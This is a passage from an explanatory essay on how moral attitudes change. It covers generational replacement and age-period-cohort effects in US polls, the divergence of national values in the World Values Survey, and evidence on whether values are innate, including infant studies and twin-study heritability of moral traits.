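| Gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable | 81% | 64% | 48% | 62% |
| Changing one's gender is morally acceptable | 57% | 40% | 24% | 38% |

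Support for same-sex marriage is 26 points higher in the youngest group than in the oldest. Their average ages differ by roughly 42 years, so support falls by about 0.6 points for each year of age. If new adults resemble today's under-35s, replacement should therefore raise support by about 0.6 points a year. Yet total support has fallen since 2023 by about 1.1 points a year, based on averages of three polls. Support within cohorts must therefore have dropped by about 1.7 points a year, as fast as total support once rose. Sampling error makes these figures rough, but the General Social Survey has also recorded a slight rise in opposition to same-sex relations since 2020.

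By the same calculation, replacement alone would have raised acceptance of changing one's gender by about 0.8 points a year. Acceptance instead fell from 46% in 2021 to 38% in 2026, so it must have dropped by about 2.4 points a year within cohorts.

A wide gap between young and old therefore predicts future opinion poorly. It shows which way generational replacement is shifting opinion, but people who are already adults can change their views in the opposite direction, and faster than replacement does.

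### Growing older or born earlier

Older Americans might be less accepting because they are old or because they grew up in less accepting times. These explanations lead to different forecasts, and even decades of surveys cannot fully separate them.

Suppose that approval changes by a points with each year of a person's age, by p points with each calendar year for everyone, and by c points with each later year of birth. Researchers call these the age, period and cohort effects. Then, apart from a constant,

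approval = a × age + p × year + c × birth year.

But age is simply the year minus the birth year, so this is the same as

approval = (a + p) × year + (c − a) × birth year.

Surveys can measure a + p, the yearly change within a cohort, and c − a, the difference between people born a year apart when they answer in the same year, but not a, p and c separately. Suppose approval rises by 1 point a year within cohorts, and in any given year each cohort is 0.6 points more approving than the one born a year earlier. Age may have no effect, with p at 1 and c at 0.6. Or approval may fall by half a point with each year of age, with p at 1.5 and c at 0.1. Both versions predict the same answers in every survey, so more surveys can't show which is right.

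Researchers can detect age effects that are not steady, such as the jump in retirement in people's sixties. Hout looked for these and found them in only 9% of his variables, many of them about work, family and social life. He could not have detected a steady drift with age, because it would look like a mixture of period and cohort effects. Separating age, period and cohort effects requires an outside assumption, such as that ageing has no effect on a particular view.

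Ageing matters less for the national average than for individuals. Adding the two measurable quantities gives (a + p) + (c − a) = p + c, so a cancels. While the mix of ages stays the same, everyone grows older but young people keep joining the population, so ageing does not shift the average. Ageing can therefore explain why Gallup's older respondents are less accepting, but not why total acceptance rose until 2022 and then fell.

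The same problem affects *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations* (Zakharin and Bates, 2026), a study of broader moral concerns based on a questionnaire given to about 2,500 adults in Britain and the United States. The questionnaire measures six concerns, four of which the researchers classify as "binding" because they help to hold a group together: loyalty, respect for authority, purity and rewarding people according to what they contribute. The expected binding score was 0.78 standard deviations higher for an 80-year-old than for an 18-year-old. Older people were less concerned about equality, while concern about harm and suffering hardly varied with age.

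If the 0.78 gap is entirely a cohort difference, today's young people will keep their low scores, and the population's average will fall by about 0.78 standard deviations over the next 62 years as they replace older people. If it is entirely an effect of ageing, today's 18-year-olds will think like today's 80-year-olds when they are 80, and the average will stay the same. The survey results fit both explanations equally well because each person answered only once.

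Zakharin and Bates acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of age from those of cohort and period, although elsewhere they suggest that experience may teach people to value authority and tradition. The relation with age was nearly twice as strong in their American sample as in their British one, implying gaps of roughly 1.1 and 0.6 standard deviations. This is weak evidence against a universal process of maturing, which would more naturally produce similar gaps, but differences in who joined the online samples could also explain the contrast.

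Both explanations may be partly right. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* cites an analysis of American election surveys in which younger generations were more liberal than older ones, and each generation became more conservative as it aged. This is compatible with Hout's finding that answers within cohorts mostly became more liberal, because "conservative" is partly a comparison with other people. Someone whose views have become more liberal, but more slowly than the country's, may reasonably start to call themselves conservative.

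### Speed, reversals and longer lives

How quickly a moral change can be undone depends on how it came about. If adults of all ages have changed their minds, they can change them back within a few years, as may now be happening with same-sex marriage. A change that came through replacement, such as the acceptance of premarital sex, is likely to last longer. Unless adults changed their minds, it would reverse only if new cohorts grew up with the earlier view, and they would take decades to become a majority.

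Longer lives also slow the change that comes from replacement. If adult life lasted 120 years instead of 60, a 50-point gap between entering and leaving cohorts would move the average by only 0.4 points a year. A one-off difference between generations would take 120 years to work its way through the population.

If each new cohort continued to be slightly more liberal than the last, however, longer lives would slow change only for a time. If adult lifespans doubled from 60 to 120 years and the number of births stayed the same, hardly anyone would die of old age for 60 years. The adult population would double, and the average view would move at half its former speed. After that, the people dying would have been born 120 years before the new adults instead of 60, so the gap between their views would be twice as wide, and the average would return to its old speed. It would then lag about 60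 years behind the views of the youngest adults, compared with 30 today.

These calculations leave out people changing their minds, which longer lives would not necessarily slow. Opinion on same-sex marriage shifted among both old and young people, and people with a century left to live could change in the same way. But adults under 30 would make up a tenth of the adult population instead of a fifth, so a smaller share would be at the age when some views are still forming. Older people might also stay longer in jobs where they teach and govern the young. New cohorts might then differ less from their elders from the start, and the slowdown could become permanent.

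## Are the world's societies converging on the same values?

Most of the detailed evidence on changing moral attitudes comes from the United States and Britain, where opinion has moved in much the same way. Other countries may follow as they get richer, which should make the world's societies more alike. But they may also be changing in different directions, or hardly at all.

### Rival predictions

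Many social scientists used to expect convergence. They thought modernisation (industry, trade, schooling and city life) would weaken local traditions everywhere. Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels wrote in 1848 that national differences were vanishing as the world market grew. After the Cold War, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued that liberal democracy and market economies were the final form of government. Many people took this to mean that cultures would also become alike, although Talhelm (2026), in *Is modernization widening cultural differences?*, points out that Fukuyama did not claim this.

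Ronald Inglehart, another political scientist, thought that economic security changes values more than contact with the West does. People who no longer worry about survival put more weight on self-expression and less on obeying the group. Christian Welzel calls values that favour individual freedom "emancipative values". His index combines 12 survey questions on four subjects: choice in private life (whether homosexuality, abortion and divorce can be justified), equality between men and women, independence in children, and ordinary people's say in public decisions. He argues that wealth and security strengthen these values, which then help to bring about democracy.

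This theory implies convergence only if poorer countries catch up with richer ones. Inglehart himself expected societies to move in the same direction on "parallel trajectories", which would keep them as far apart as before.

The sociologist Shmuel Eisenstadt doubted that societies were moving in a common direction. He wrote of "multiple modernities", meaning that countries can adopt the same institutions, such as universities, and run them according to different values. Samuel Huntington went further in *The Clash of Civilizations*, predicting that more contact between civilisations would make people more aware of their differences and that old religious divisions would return.

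### Measuring the distance between countries

These theories disagree about how far apart countries are in their values, which a worldwide average can't measure. Jackson and Medvedev (2024) therefore measured the distance directly in *Worldwide divergence of values*. They analysed answers given up to 2022 by 406,185 people in the World Values Survey, a series of national surveys that began in 1981. The answers came from the 76 countries that had taken part at least twice. They chose 40 questions about values that interviewers had asked in all seven rounds. The questions cover subjects such as what children should learn, whom people would not want as neighbours, and whether divorce or cheating on taxes can be justified.

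Jackson and Medvedev converted every answer to a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged the answers within each country. For each question and wave, they calculated the standard deviation of the country averages, which is roughly how far a typical country lies from the mean of all countries. If the standard deviation rises from wave to wave, countries are diverging. Every country counts equally, so Norway has as much weight as India.

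Countries' values can diverge without moving in opposite directions. Suppose three countries score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on some question, which gives a standard deviation of 0.10. If all three scores rise by 0.3, the standard deviation stays at 0.10, as Inglehart's parallel trajectories would imply. If only the highest score rises by 0.3, the standard deviation rises to 0.26.

Variation between countries increased on 27 of the 40 questions. From the first wave to the last, it rose by 141% on whether homosexuality can be justified, 94% on prostitution, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on the importance of obedience in children. The other three of the seven questions with the strongest divergence were about divorce, suicide and abortion. Countries tended to diverge more on questions that were more closely related to emancipative values (a correlation of 0.54). A question's relation to religious or secular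 values made no clear difference.

The percentages make the overall change look bigger than it was. Jackson and Medvedev also measured each country's distance from the global median on each question. On a scale from 0 to 1, this distance grew by about 0.003 per wave, or about 0.02 over the whole period. Countries moved far apart on a few questions about sex, family and death, but not very far on the average question.

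The 141% figure is also less certain than the divergence itself, because many countries joined the survey after the first wave. In one part of the study, Jackson and Medvedev could compare only 11 countries in the first wave but 52 in the seventh. To check that newcomers had not created the divergence, they looked at 33 countries that took part in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. These countries were further from the global median in both later decades than in the 1990s, so the divergence was real, but the difference was only about 0.01.

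In the same 33 countries, there was no significant change between the 2000s and the 2010s. On the seven questions with the strongest divergence, variation rose mainly during the first five waves and levelled off from roughly the late 2000s. Jackson and Medvedev tried several curves and concluded that divergence had slowed gradually rather than stopped at one point.

New surveys should help to show whether the plateau has lasted. The World Values Survey began its eighth wave in January 2024 and planned to continue it until 2026. According to the European Values Study's *Survey 2026*, its fieldwork began in a first country in December 2025, with others following during 2026. Some national results are out, including those for Greece, where the research organisation diaNEOsis reports more interest in politics in 2025 than in the previous wave. But one country's results can't show whether countries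 have moved closer together.

### Who moved and who stood still

This table gives three of Jackson and Medvedev's comparisons. The figures for Australia and Pakistan come from the first and latest surveys in each country, and those for Canada and Hong Kong cover about 20 years starting in 2000.

| Question | More emancipative country | Less emancipative country | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obedience is an important quality in children | Australia: 39% to 18% | Pakistan: 32% to 49% | 7 to 31 points |
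| Divorce can be justified (0 to 1) | Australia: 0.45 to 0.74 | Pakistan: 0.10 to 0.15 | 0.35 to 0.59 |
| Homosexuality can be justified (0 to 1) | Canada: 0.49 to 0.74 | Hong Kong: 0.29 to 0.44 | 0.20 to 0.30 |

Australians at first valued obedience slightly more than Pakistanis did, but Australians came to value it less and Pakistanis came to value it more, until Pakistanis valued it more than Australians. Australians also became much more accepting of divorce, while Pakistanis hardly changed. People in both Canada and Hong Kong became more accepting of homosexuality, but Canadians changed more.

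The second pattern seems to be common. On the seven most divergent questions, average views became more emancipative in Europe, Oceania and the Americas but stayed about the same in Asia and Africa. The online appendix to *Why the Future Cannot Be Predicted*, a critique of Welzel's work, shows a similar result for his whole index. The index rose in countries that were already democracies in 1995. In 29 countries that were not free or only partly free at the time, the average rose only from 0.35 to 0.36.

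Some countries changed much more than that average. Colombia rose from 0.29 to 0.43 and Vietnam from 0.33 to 0.40, while Bangladesh fell from 0.38 to 0.30. China slipped from 0.41 to 0.39 despite decades of rapid economic growth. So some countries outside the established democracies became more emancipative, but about as many stayed about the same or became less so.

Welzel has published rising trends for many of the same countries, which the critics attribute to his method. They say he re-estimates the survey results by treating the whole difference between old and young people as a lasting difference between generations, then adds a further increase for every year that passes. The first step assumes that people's views do not change as they age, though they may. The second produces a rise whatever people answered. If this description is right, the re-estimated figures cannot test whether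 emancipative values are spreading, and the original survey answers are better evidence.

In every wave, countries with similar incomes tended to have similar values, and income was the strongest predictor of similarity that Jackson and Medvedev found. But wealth was not linked to values in the same way everywhere. Richer countries had more unusual values in Europe, but not in Asia or Africa. Canada and Hong Kong each had a GDP per person of about $25,000 in 2000 and about $50,000 in 2020, yet the gap between their attitudes to homosexuality grew by half. Other things may explain this divergence, such as Hong Kong's transfer from British to Chinese rule in 1997, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effects of wealth, though it does count against the idea that wealth alone determines a country's values.

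Talhelm, discussing the 2024 results, suggests that the money and freedom modernisation brings can allow people to act on values they already have, so societies that start with different values grow further apart. In Hong Kong, for example, the share of people who thought it important for children to learn responsibility rose from 19% to 52%, while in Canada it fell from 53% to 47%.

Talhelm also compares Chinese provinces. Rice farming used to require neighbours to share water and labour, and he argues that this left rice-growing regions more collectivist than wheat-growing ones. He measured collectivism from census records of divorce, people living alone and three-generation households. The correlation between collectivism and a province's history of rice farming rose from 0.18 in 1982 to 0.38 in 2020, even though both rice-growing and wheat-growing provinces became far richer.

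The Chinese evidence is weaker than it looks. China has only about 30 provinces, so chance could explain much of the rise in the correlation. The evidence also fits poorly with Talhelm's own expectations. He thinks modernisation should have similar effects everywhere on behaviour that depends on money, such as divorce and living alone, and that differences are more likely to grow in attitudes. But his measure of collectivism includes divorce and living alone. The seed model plausibly explains the worldwide survey results, but researchers have yet to test it properly.

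### Closer to the neighbours

Although values diverged worldwide, Jackson and Medvedev found signs that countries in the same region were converging. They measured the distance between the values of every pair of countries and tested possible predictors of it, including geographic distance and differences in wealth, religion and political rights. The effect of geographic distance rose from 0.16 in the first wave to 0.35 in the seventh. In the latest results, South Korea and Singapore have more similar values than New Zealand and the Netherlands, though all four are rich.

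The effect of geography could grow stronger without neighbours becoming more alike, if distant countries moved apart. The evidence for Europe is more direct. Akaliyski and Welzel (2020), in *Clashing Values*, analysed surveys from 1990 to 2014 and found that the former communist countries that joined the European Union had moved closer to Western Europe on emancipative values. European values were no longer divided along the old Iron Curtain, but a new gap had opened between the Union and its eastern neighbours.

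This partly matches Huntington's prediction that Catholic and Protestant countries would return to the West after communism and that Orthodox ones would be torn. Akaliyski and Welzel reject Huntington's view that culture is fixed, and they explain the new gap by identity. Western leaders, they argue, present emancipative values as part of who their people are, while leaders elsewhere reject these values as foreign. Membership of the Union may also have spread its values through laws, media and travel. But the countries that joined may have been moving towards Western values anyway.

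Akaliyski and Welzel also expected Russia and Turkey to turn away from emancipative values, although output per person in both had more than quadrupled between 1990 and 2011. The original survey answers in *Why the Future Cannot Be Predicted* show little change, with Russia going from 0.38 to 0.40 on the index and Turkey from 0.38 to 0.36. Here, too, much of the growing gap seems to come from values shifting in the West while those in other countries changed little.

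### Moving the same way and growing apart

Some researchers have found that many countries are changing in the same direction, toward more individualism. In *Global Increases in Individualism* (2017), Henri Santos, Michael Varnum and Igor Grossmann examined 51 years of data from 78 countries. They measured individualist practices by household size, divorce and living alone, and individualist values by questions about friends and family, independence in children and self-expression as a national goal. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Individualistic Practices and Values Increasing Around the World*, individualism rose by about 12% worldwide from 1960. Practices became substantially more individualist in 34 of 41 countries, and values did in 39 of 53. China was one of five countries where individualist values clearly declined.

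This is compatible with the 2024 results. Santos, Varnum and Grossmann asked whether countries were moving in the same direction, and noted that the differences between countries were still large. Jackson and Medvedev asked whether the differences were growing. Canada and Hong Kong show how two societies can move in the same direction while the differences between them grow.

The gap between two countries can grow even when both change at the same underlying speed. Suppose 20% of people in one country and 5% in another approve of something, and the odds of approval multiply by 1.9 every ten years in both. After 40 years, approval is about 77% in the first country and 41% in the second, so the gap has grown from 15 points to 36. After 80 years, approval is about 98% and 90%, and the gap has shrunk to 8 points. A researcher who studied only the first 40 years would report divergence, although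 the second country was following the same path later.

In *Global directions of change in moral norms*, Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) studied 33 moral issues in 94 societies. They estimated that the odds of thinking that homosexuality can be justified grew by an average factor of 1.9 worldwide. They also split the societies into two random groups 300 times. The pattern of change across issues was similar in the two groups every time, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.95.

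Strimling and colleagues attribute the common direction to the arguments people use. They argue that almost everyone cares about harm, fairness and liberty, but only moral conservatives are also moved by loyalty, authority and purity. When people discuss an issue, liberals therefore drift towards the opinion better supported by arguments from harm, fairness and liberty. As that opinion becomes more common, conservatives hear it more often and adopt it too. This happens faster in societies with more liberals, so societies move apart at first. In the mathematical model, however, this opinion eventually prevails everywhere and the gap closes.

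Opinions did tend to move in the direction these arguments favoured (a correlation of 0.63). They also moved faster in more liberal societies, although the evidence for this difference is modest. One clear exception was support for equal rights for immigrants, which fell even though the arguments favoured them. The theory also has trouble explaining cases like Pakistan, where people came to value obedience more. Hong Kong might be following the same path as Canada after a later start, but a later start would not explain why a country moved in the opposite direction.

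Everyday manners have changed more uniformly. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, compared what people in 22 societies considered appropriate in the early 2000s and in 2023 to 2024. Crying became more acceptable in all 22 societies, and arguing became less acceptable in 19. The changes were small, and the samples were mostly students and other easily recruited people. The results suggest that countries can share a trend in everyday manners while drawing apart on divorce or homosexuality.

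### Disagreement and equilibrium

Countries can grow further apart in their values even while each approaches an equilibrium. In the toy model from the first section, approval settles at 75%, or at 50% if people who disapprove of the practice change their minds less often. If two countries start at 20% approval but have these two different equilibria, the gap between them will grow from zero to 25 points as each approaches its own. Lasting differences in religion, wealth or government could keep real countries apart in the same way.

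Agreement between countries also doesn't show that their values have settled. The countries in the survey differed much less over homosexuality in the early 1980s than they do now. Countries that copy one another may stay close together while they all keep changing. Variation between countries stays constant if they all move by the same amount, so its recent plateau is ambiguous.

Robin Hanson discusses the 2024 findings in *World Value Drift*, but divergence is not necessarily drift, because wealth, religion and governments may be pushing countries in different directions. Comparing countries also doesn't show whether one country's values recover after a disturbance, which requires following that country over time.

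## Which parts of human values come from the genome?

Australians and Pakistanis disagree about divorce and about how obedient children should be, but in both countries most parents love their children and most adults resent being cheated. If these shared feelings come from the genome, they could stay much the same while moral attitudes change. Researchers disagree about how much of human motivation comes from the genome. The question is hard to settle partly because twin studies, the best-known method for studying genes and values, measure what makes people differ, not what they have in common.

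### How selection shapes what people want

Suppose a new gene variant makes ripe fruit taste a little better to the people who carry it. Where food is scarce, they eat more fruit, survive hard seasons slightly more often and leave slightly more children, some of whom inherit the variant. After enough generations, nearly everyone has it and likes sweet things. This can happen without anyone wanting descendants or knowing that eating fruit affects how many they have.

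The same process can explain why people want status and care about their children. People of high standing tended to have more allies, food and mates, and babies whose parents ignored them usually died. These drives spread because they led to surviving offspring in past environments, and they persist even where they no longer have that effect. People drink diet cola, which has the taste of sugar without the calories. Couples who use contraception still want sex. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would pay sperm banks to take his donations, but hardly any men do.

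Some motives may have begun as side effects. *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, guesses that empathy did. Our ancestors needed to predict which companions were friends and which were about to betray them. Brains are hard to predict, but each ancestor had a similar brain to use as a model, and could imagine being the other person. Imagining another person's feelings partly affected their own, which is why people wince when they see a rock land on somebody else's toe. On this account, feelings for friends, lovers and relatives later broadened into a general kindness, because they evolved before humans could reason explicitly about whom it was useful to help.

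Yudkowsky and Soares say that the real story is probably more complicated, and such a story is much easier to think of than to test. They also think culture played a large part. Christian universalism, the belief that one God made all human beings, helped to end slavery, and they doubt that people would have come to value all humans equally without a belief like it. History happened only once, so we can use it to show that the belief contributed but not that it was necessary. If they are right, the capacity for sympathy is an evolved motivation, while the conviction that every stranger deserves it is part of cultural morality.

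### Can a genome specify a concept?

A gene variant can make people like sugar more by acting on the tongue or the nerves that lead from it. It is harder to see how a variant could make people value justice. The AI researcher Alex Turner (2022), in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, argues that no gene could do so directly.

His argument starts from the fact that people learn abstract concepts during their lives. His main example is death, but the argument applies equally well to justice. Each child's brain stores the concept in a different pattern of connections. The genome is fixed at conception, so it can't include instructions for wiring a feeling of approval to a pattern whose location nobody could predict. Engineers have a similar problem with artificial neural networks. Before training a network, they can't write code that will reliably find whatever the network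 later uses to represent trees.

The senses are different, because the nerve cells that carry signals from the eye sit in predictable places. The genome could therefore build a crude detector for cute faces and connect it to the brain's reward system. Turner thinks that the genome supplies simple circuits like this one, along with general machinery for learning, and that people's other values develop from these. He thinks the genome cannot detect, for example, thoughts about one's family, about seeking power or about cheating on a partner.

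Turner argues that people born blind develop very different functional areas in the brain, so a built-in circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would miss it in them. Yet blind people care about others. This is his reply to the objection that concepts end up in roughly the same part of everyone's brain, where such a circuit could find them. He put the chance that the genome has access to several such interesting mental events at 4%, then 8%, and finally 3%.

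In *The heritability of human values*, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2022) objected that the same argument would imply that the genome can't build a spine or a retina, since it can't scan a finished one either. Quintin Pope, who developed these ideas with Turner, replied in the comments that the difficulty applies only to circuits that have to find a concept inside a learned model of the world. Pope's reply seems right, because a spine can grow without finding anything the individual has learned.

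Miller made a better argument in the same exchange, taken from the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby. A genome can leave out whatever the environment reliably supplies. It does not need to specify how objects fall, because every child sees objects fall. Every child also meets carers, rivals and unequal shares of food. A sense of fairness could therefore be learned and still develop in nearly everyone, because evolution had shaped the learning to rely on these shared experiences.

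Other readers of Turner's essay proposed indirect routes from genes to concepts. Animals were regulating hunger and avoiding danger long before they had large learning brains, so the genome could attach learning to bodily signals that already existed. An animal would then learn to seek whatever relieves its hunger. Imprinting is another possible route. A young bird may have only a simple detector for something large that moves nearby, which is normally its mother. What the bird learns about her then gradually replaces the detector. Newly hatched geese sometimes follow a human instead, as we would expect if the detector is this crude. The older bodily systems made Turner less certain, but he did not see how they would make love of family easier to build in.

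People seem to be born with a tendency to pay attention to snakes rather than a fear of them, even though the fear looks like a clear case of a built-in attitude to a particular thing. A reader of Steven Byrnes's essay *Heritability: Five Battles* (2025) quoted a review of the experiments. If the fear were built in, people should learn to associate electric shocks with snakes faster than with flowers, but researchers have rarely found this. Infants of six to nine months show a larger drop in heart rate when they watch snakes than when they watch elephants, and a falling heart rate is a sign of attention, not fear. People who notice snakes more readily have more chances to learn to fear them.

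Experience can shape even what people see. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. A 1966 study of 16 societies found that American undergraduates saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer, while San foragers in the Kalahari did not experience the illusion. The researchers suggested that growing up among square corners produces it. The study has been cited against the idea that the brain's wiring is fixed.

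Byrnes, a neuroscience and AI researcher, took a middle position in the comments on *The heritability of human values*. He likes thousands of things, including a certain brand of chocolate, the Charles River and his neighbour, and doesn't have a gene for each. Genes affect his sense of taste and perhaps his sense of beauty, and the rest comes from experience. He guesses that a description of the brain's innate reward system would take thousands of lines of computer code, while a description of everything one adult wants would take millions or billions. The reward system can also change as the body matures, as when sexual desire grows at puberty.

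Both sides therefore accept innate rewards and a great deal of learning, but disagree about how many rewards are innate and how specific they are. Turner's argument makes a gene for the concept of justice very unlikely, but it does not rule out inherited tendencies to feel angry at losing a share, guilty after hurting a friend and pleased by others' approval. Together, these tendencies could lead children in every society to form some idea of justice.

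### Do all societies share a core of moral rules?

The largest search for universal moral rules supports the idea of a common core. In 2019 the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and two colleagues published a study of ethnographers' accounts of 60 societies. They looked for moral judgements of seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property. Of the 962 judgements they found, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where people admired those who stole openly to show their dominance.

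This is good evidence that people everywhere approve of cooperation, but weaker evidence that this approval is innate. All societies face similar problems, such as how to share food and deter theft, and people may have found similar solutions through experience. A practice can be universal without being innate, as cooking is. The seven rules are also very general. Two peoples may both think it good to help relatives but disagree about whether a cousin counts, or both respect property though only one allows slavery. Curry's results are therefore compatible with most of the moral change that surveys and historians have recorded.

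Studies of infants could separate inherited tendencies from learned ones more directly, since babies have had little time to learn moral rules. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants aged six and ten months a wooden shape with eyes that was trying to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When the researchers offered the infants both characters, 26 of 28 reached for the helper.

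This famous result has not held up well. A collaboration of 37 laboratories, which included Hamlin, repeated the experiment with videos instead of live puppets and reported in 2024 on 567 infants. About 49% of those who watched the helper and the hinderer chose the helper, close to the 50% expected by chance. Infants may respond differently to a live show, so the new study does not prove that they lack a preference. But the original sample was tiny, and the results from the much larger one do not support the claim that babies judge others before they can talk.

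### How twin studies work

Researchers who study genes and values have mostly asked why people in the same society differ. Identical twins have practically the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both usually grow up together, so if genes affect a value, identical twins should be more alike in it than fraternal twins.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* sets out the standard calculation. It divides the variation in a population into three parts that add up to 1: A for genes whose effects simply add up, C for the environment that twins have in common, and E for everything that makes identical twins differ. The correlation between identical twins is then

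r(identical) = A + C,

and since fraternal twins share only half of the relevant genetic variation,

r(fraternal) = A/2 + C.

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves A/2, so A = 2 × [r(identical) − r(fraternal)]. In the encyclopedia's example, the heights of identical twins correlate at 0.95 and those of fraternal twins at 0.55, so A is 0.8, C is 0.15 and E is 0.05. The heritability of height in this population is therefore 80%, meaning 80% of the variation in height is associated with genetic differences.

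The calculation assumes that identical twins don't grow up in more similar conditions just because people know they are identical. Studies of twins whose parents were wrong about whether the twins were identical generally support this assumption, according to *Heritability: Five Battles*. The calculation also assumes that genes don't work in combination. Identical twins share every combination and fraternal twins share few, so combined effects make the formula overstate A. For example, if the correlations were 0.5 for identical twins and 0.2 for fraternal twins, A would be 0.6 and C would be −0.1, which is impossible for a share of the variation.

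Studies of DNA itself give much lower figures. The psychologist Eric Turkheimer, whom Byrnes quotes in the comments on *Heritability: Five Battles*, writes that scores based on people's gene variants account for under 5% of the differences in personality, while twin studies typically suggest 40% or 50%. Byrnes thinks gene combinations explain most of the gap for personality. Turkheimer is more sceptical of the twin estimates. Until researchers settle what explains the gap, the figures from twin studies are best treated as rough estimates.

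### Are moral values heritable?

Miller cites a 2015 analysis of twin studies, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, that found an average heritability of 49% across all traits and about 29% for social values. *Beyond culture and the family*, a review of all published twin studies of values, reports statistically significant heritability estimates from 24.5% to 85.7%. That range leaves out estimates that were too small or uncertain to reach significance, so it makes values look more heritable than they are. *Values in Middle Childhood*, a study of seven-year-old twins, detected no genetic effect on how much children valued openness to change.

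The sharpest dispute is over moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt helped to develop. It holds that moral judgements rest on a few innate concerns, such as fairness and loyalty. If these concerns are innate and people differ in them, the differences should be partly genetic. In 2016 Kevin Smith and colleagues tested this on Australian twins and found little evidence that the foundations were heritable. People's scores also changed considerably over about two years.

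Haidt replied in *Are moral foundations heritable* (2016) that Smith and colleagues had hardly measured the foundations. In their first round they asked only two questions about each. In older data from 28,596 people, Haidt found that the reliability of those questions, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.53, compared with 0.74 for his full questionnaire. Smith and colleagues had defended the short scores by showing that they correlated with longer ones at 0.73 to 0.88, but the longer scores contained the same two questions plus two more. To show that this overlap alone could produce such a correlation, Haidt filled four columns with random digits and correlated the average of two columns with the average of all four. The correlation was 0.74.

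Unreliable answers lower estimates of heritability because random errors differ between twins and so count towards E. Measured heritability roughly equals true heritability multiplied by the reliability of the measure. If true heritability were 40%, Haidt's reliabilities imply that researchers would find about 21% with two questions per foundation and 28% with the four that the twins answered in the second round. Poor measurement would therefore shrink the estimate of a genetic effect but not reduce it to zero, though a small study could fail to detect what remained.

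A later reanalysis of these questionnaires fits that pattern. It used methods deliberately chosen to inflate the heritability estimates, but still found at most 14% for the short version and 24% for the longer one. Dividing by the reliabilities gives about 26% and 34%. However, models without any genetic effect fitted the answers equally well. The Australian data are compatible with modest heritability and with none, so they neither support nor refute Haidt's theory.

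Zakharin and Bates (2022) reported two further twin studies with 2,020 people in total. The first found significant heritability for two broad factors, one for concerns about individuals and the other for the "binding" concerns that hold groups together. They estimated what the answers to many questions had in common, which filters out much of the random error in each answer. This may be why they found genetic influence where Smith and colleagues did not. The evidence now favours some heritability, at least for the broad factors.

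Twin studies find that other moral traits are also partly heritable. Eftedal, Kleppestø and colleagues (2022), in *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations*, asked 610 pairs of Norwegian twins how strongly they reacted to injustice as its victims, observers, beneficiaries and perpetrators. Two tendencies explained the pattern of answers. A principled sensitivity to injustice, whoever suffers from it, was 45% heritable. An opportunistic readiness to notice injustice as a victim but not as a perpetrator was 69% heritable. PsyPost's *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking* describes research on Australian twins in which concern for everyone's welfare was 58% heritable and willingness to harm some people for the greater good was 42% heritable. The genetic influences on these two attitudes were largely separate.

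Trust may be an exception. *Genetic Influences Are Virtually Absent for Trust* (Van Lange, Vinkhuyzen and Posthuma, 2014) studied 1,012 Dutch twins and their relatives, and estimated a heritability of 5% for trust in other people and 13% for the belief that others trust oneself. Neither figure differed significantly from zero. Random error can't easily explain the result for trust in others, since people who took the questionnaire twice, two months apart, gave fairly consistent answers (a correlation of 0.76). Van Lange and colleagues suggest that trust depends more than most traits on how other people have behaved.

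Ten years later, Kleppesto, Czajkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems*, found that trust was 25% heritable among Norwegian twins aged 56 to 71. The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because the Norwegian estimate has a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 40%, and the Dutch estimate of 5% lies just outside it. The participants also answered different questions. The Dutch said whether they would put their fate in the hands of most people around them, while the Norwegians said whether most people can be trusted or would try to take advantage. Genes probably have some influence on trust, but less than on many other traits.

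The Norwegian study also found an effect of upbringing that twin studies of values often miss. The family environment accounted for 30% of the differences in right-wing authoritarianism (a preference for tradition, obedience and strict punishment), and genes accounted for 32%. Altruism was also 32% heritable, but the family environment had no clear effect on it.

### What heritability does not measure

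Miller treats the heritability of values as evidence against Turner's view of how values develop. Pope answered that he would have guessed a heritability of about 50%, and that the theory concerns how genes influence values, not how much. Pope is right that a heritability estimate doesn't show how genes influence values. Miller's own list of heritable behaviours includes compulsive internet use, for which our ancestors cannot have evolved a special motive. People presumably inherit differences in impulsiveness or sensitivity to reward, which affect their internet use as well as their other behaviour.

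Genes can even affect behaviour through other people's prejudices. The sociologist Christopher Jencks imagined a society that despises red-haired children, starves them and keeps them out of good schools. Genes for red hair would then correlate with low test scores, and a twin study would count the difference as genetic, even though the society's treatment of the children caused it. The difference would disappear if that treatment stopped.

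Miller also points out that the heritability of many traits rises between childhood and adulthood, and argues that it should fall if genes only set up a simple reward system before birth. Byrnes replies with the example of a girl whose inherited temperament would make her receptive to authoritarian ideas. She hears none during her sheltered childhood, but as an adult she meets all sorts of people and arguments and finds the authoritarian ones appealing. Her genes contain no political doctrine, but they affect her views more once she has more views to choose from.

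A trait can also have low heritability even though genes produce it. Genes build human arms, but the number of arms a person has is barely heritable, because nearly everybody has two and most exceptions result from accidents. The same is true of any motivation that all humans have to about the same degree. If everyone's genes produced an equal dislike of pain, any remaining differences in that dislike would come from experience, and its heritability would be zero. Twin studies are therefore poor at detecting an evolved core of values, especially if that core is nearly uniform across people.

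Nor does heritability limit how far an average can move. Suppose that each person's score on some value is

score = m + g + e,

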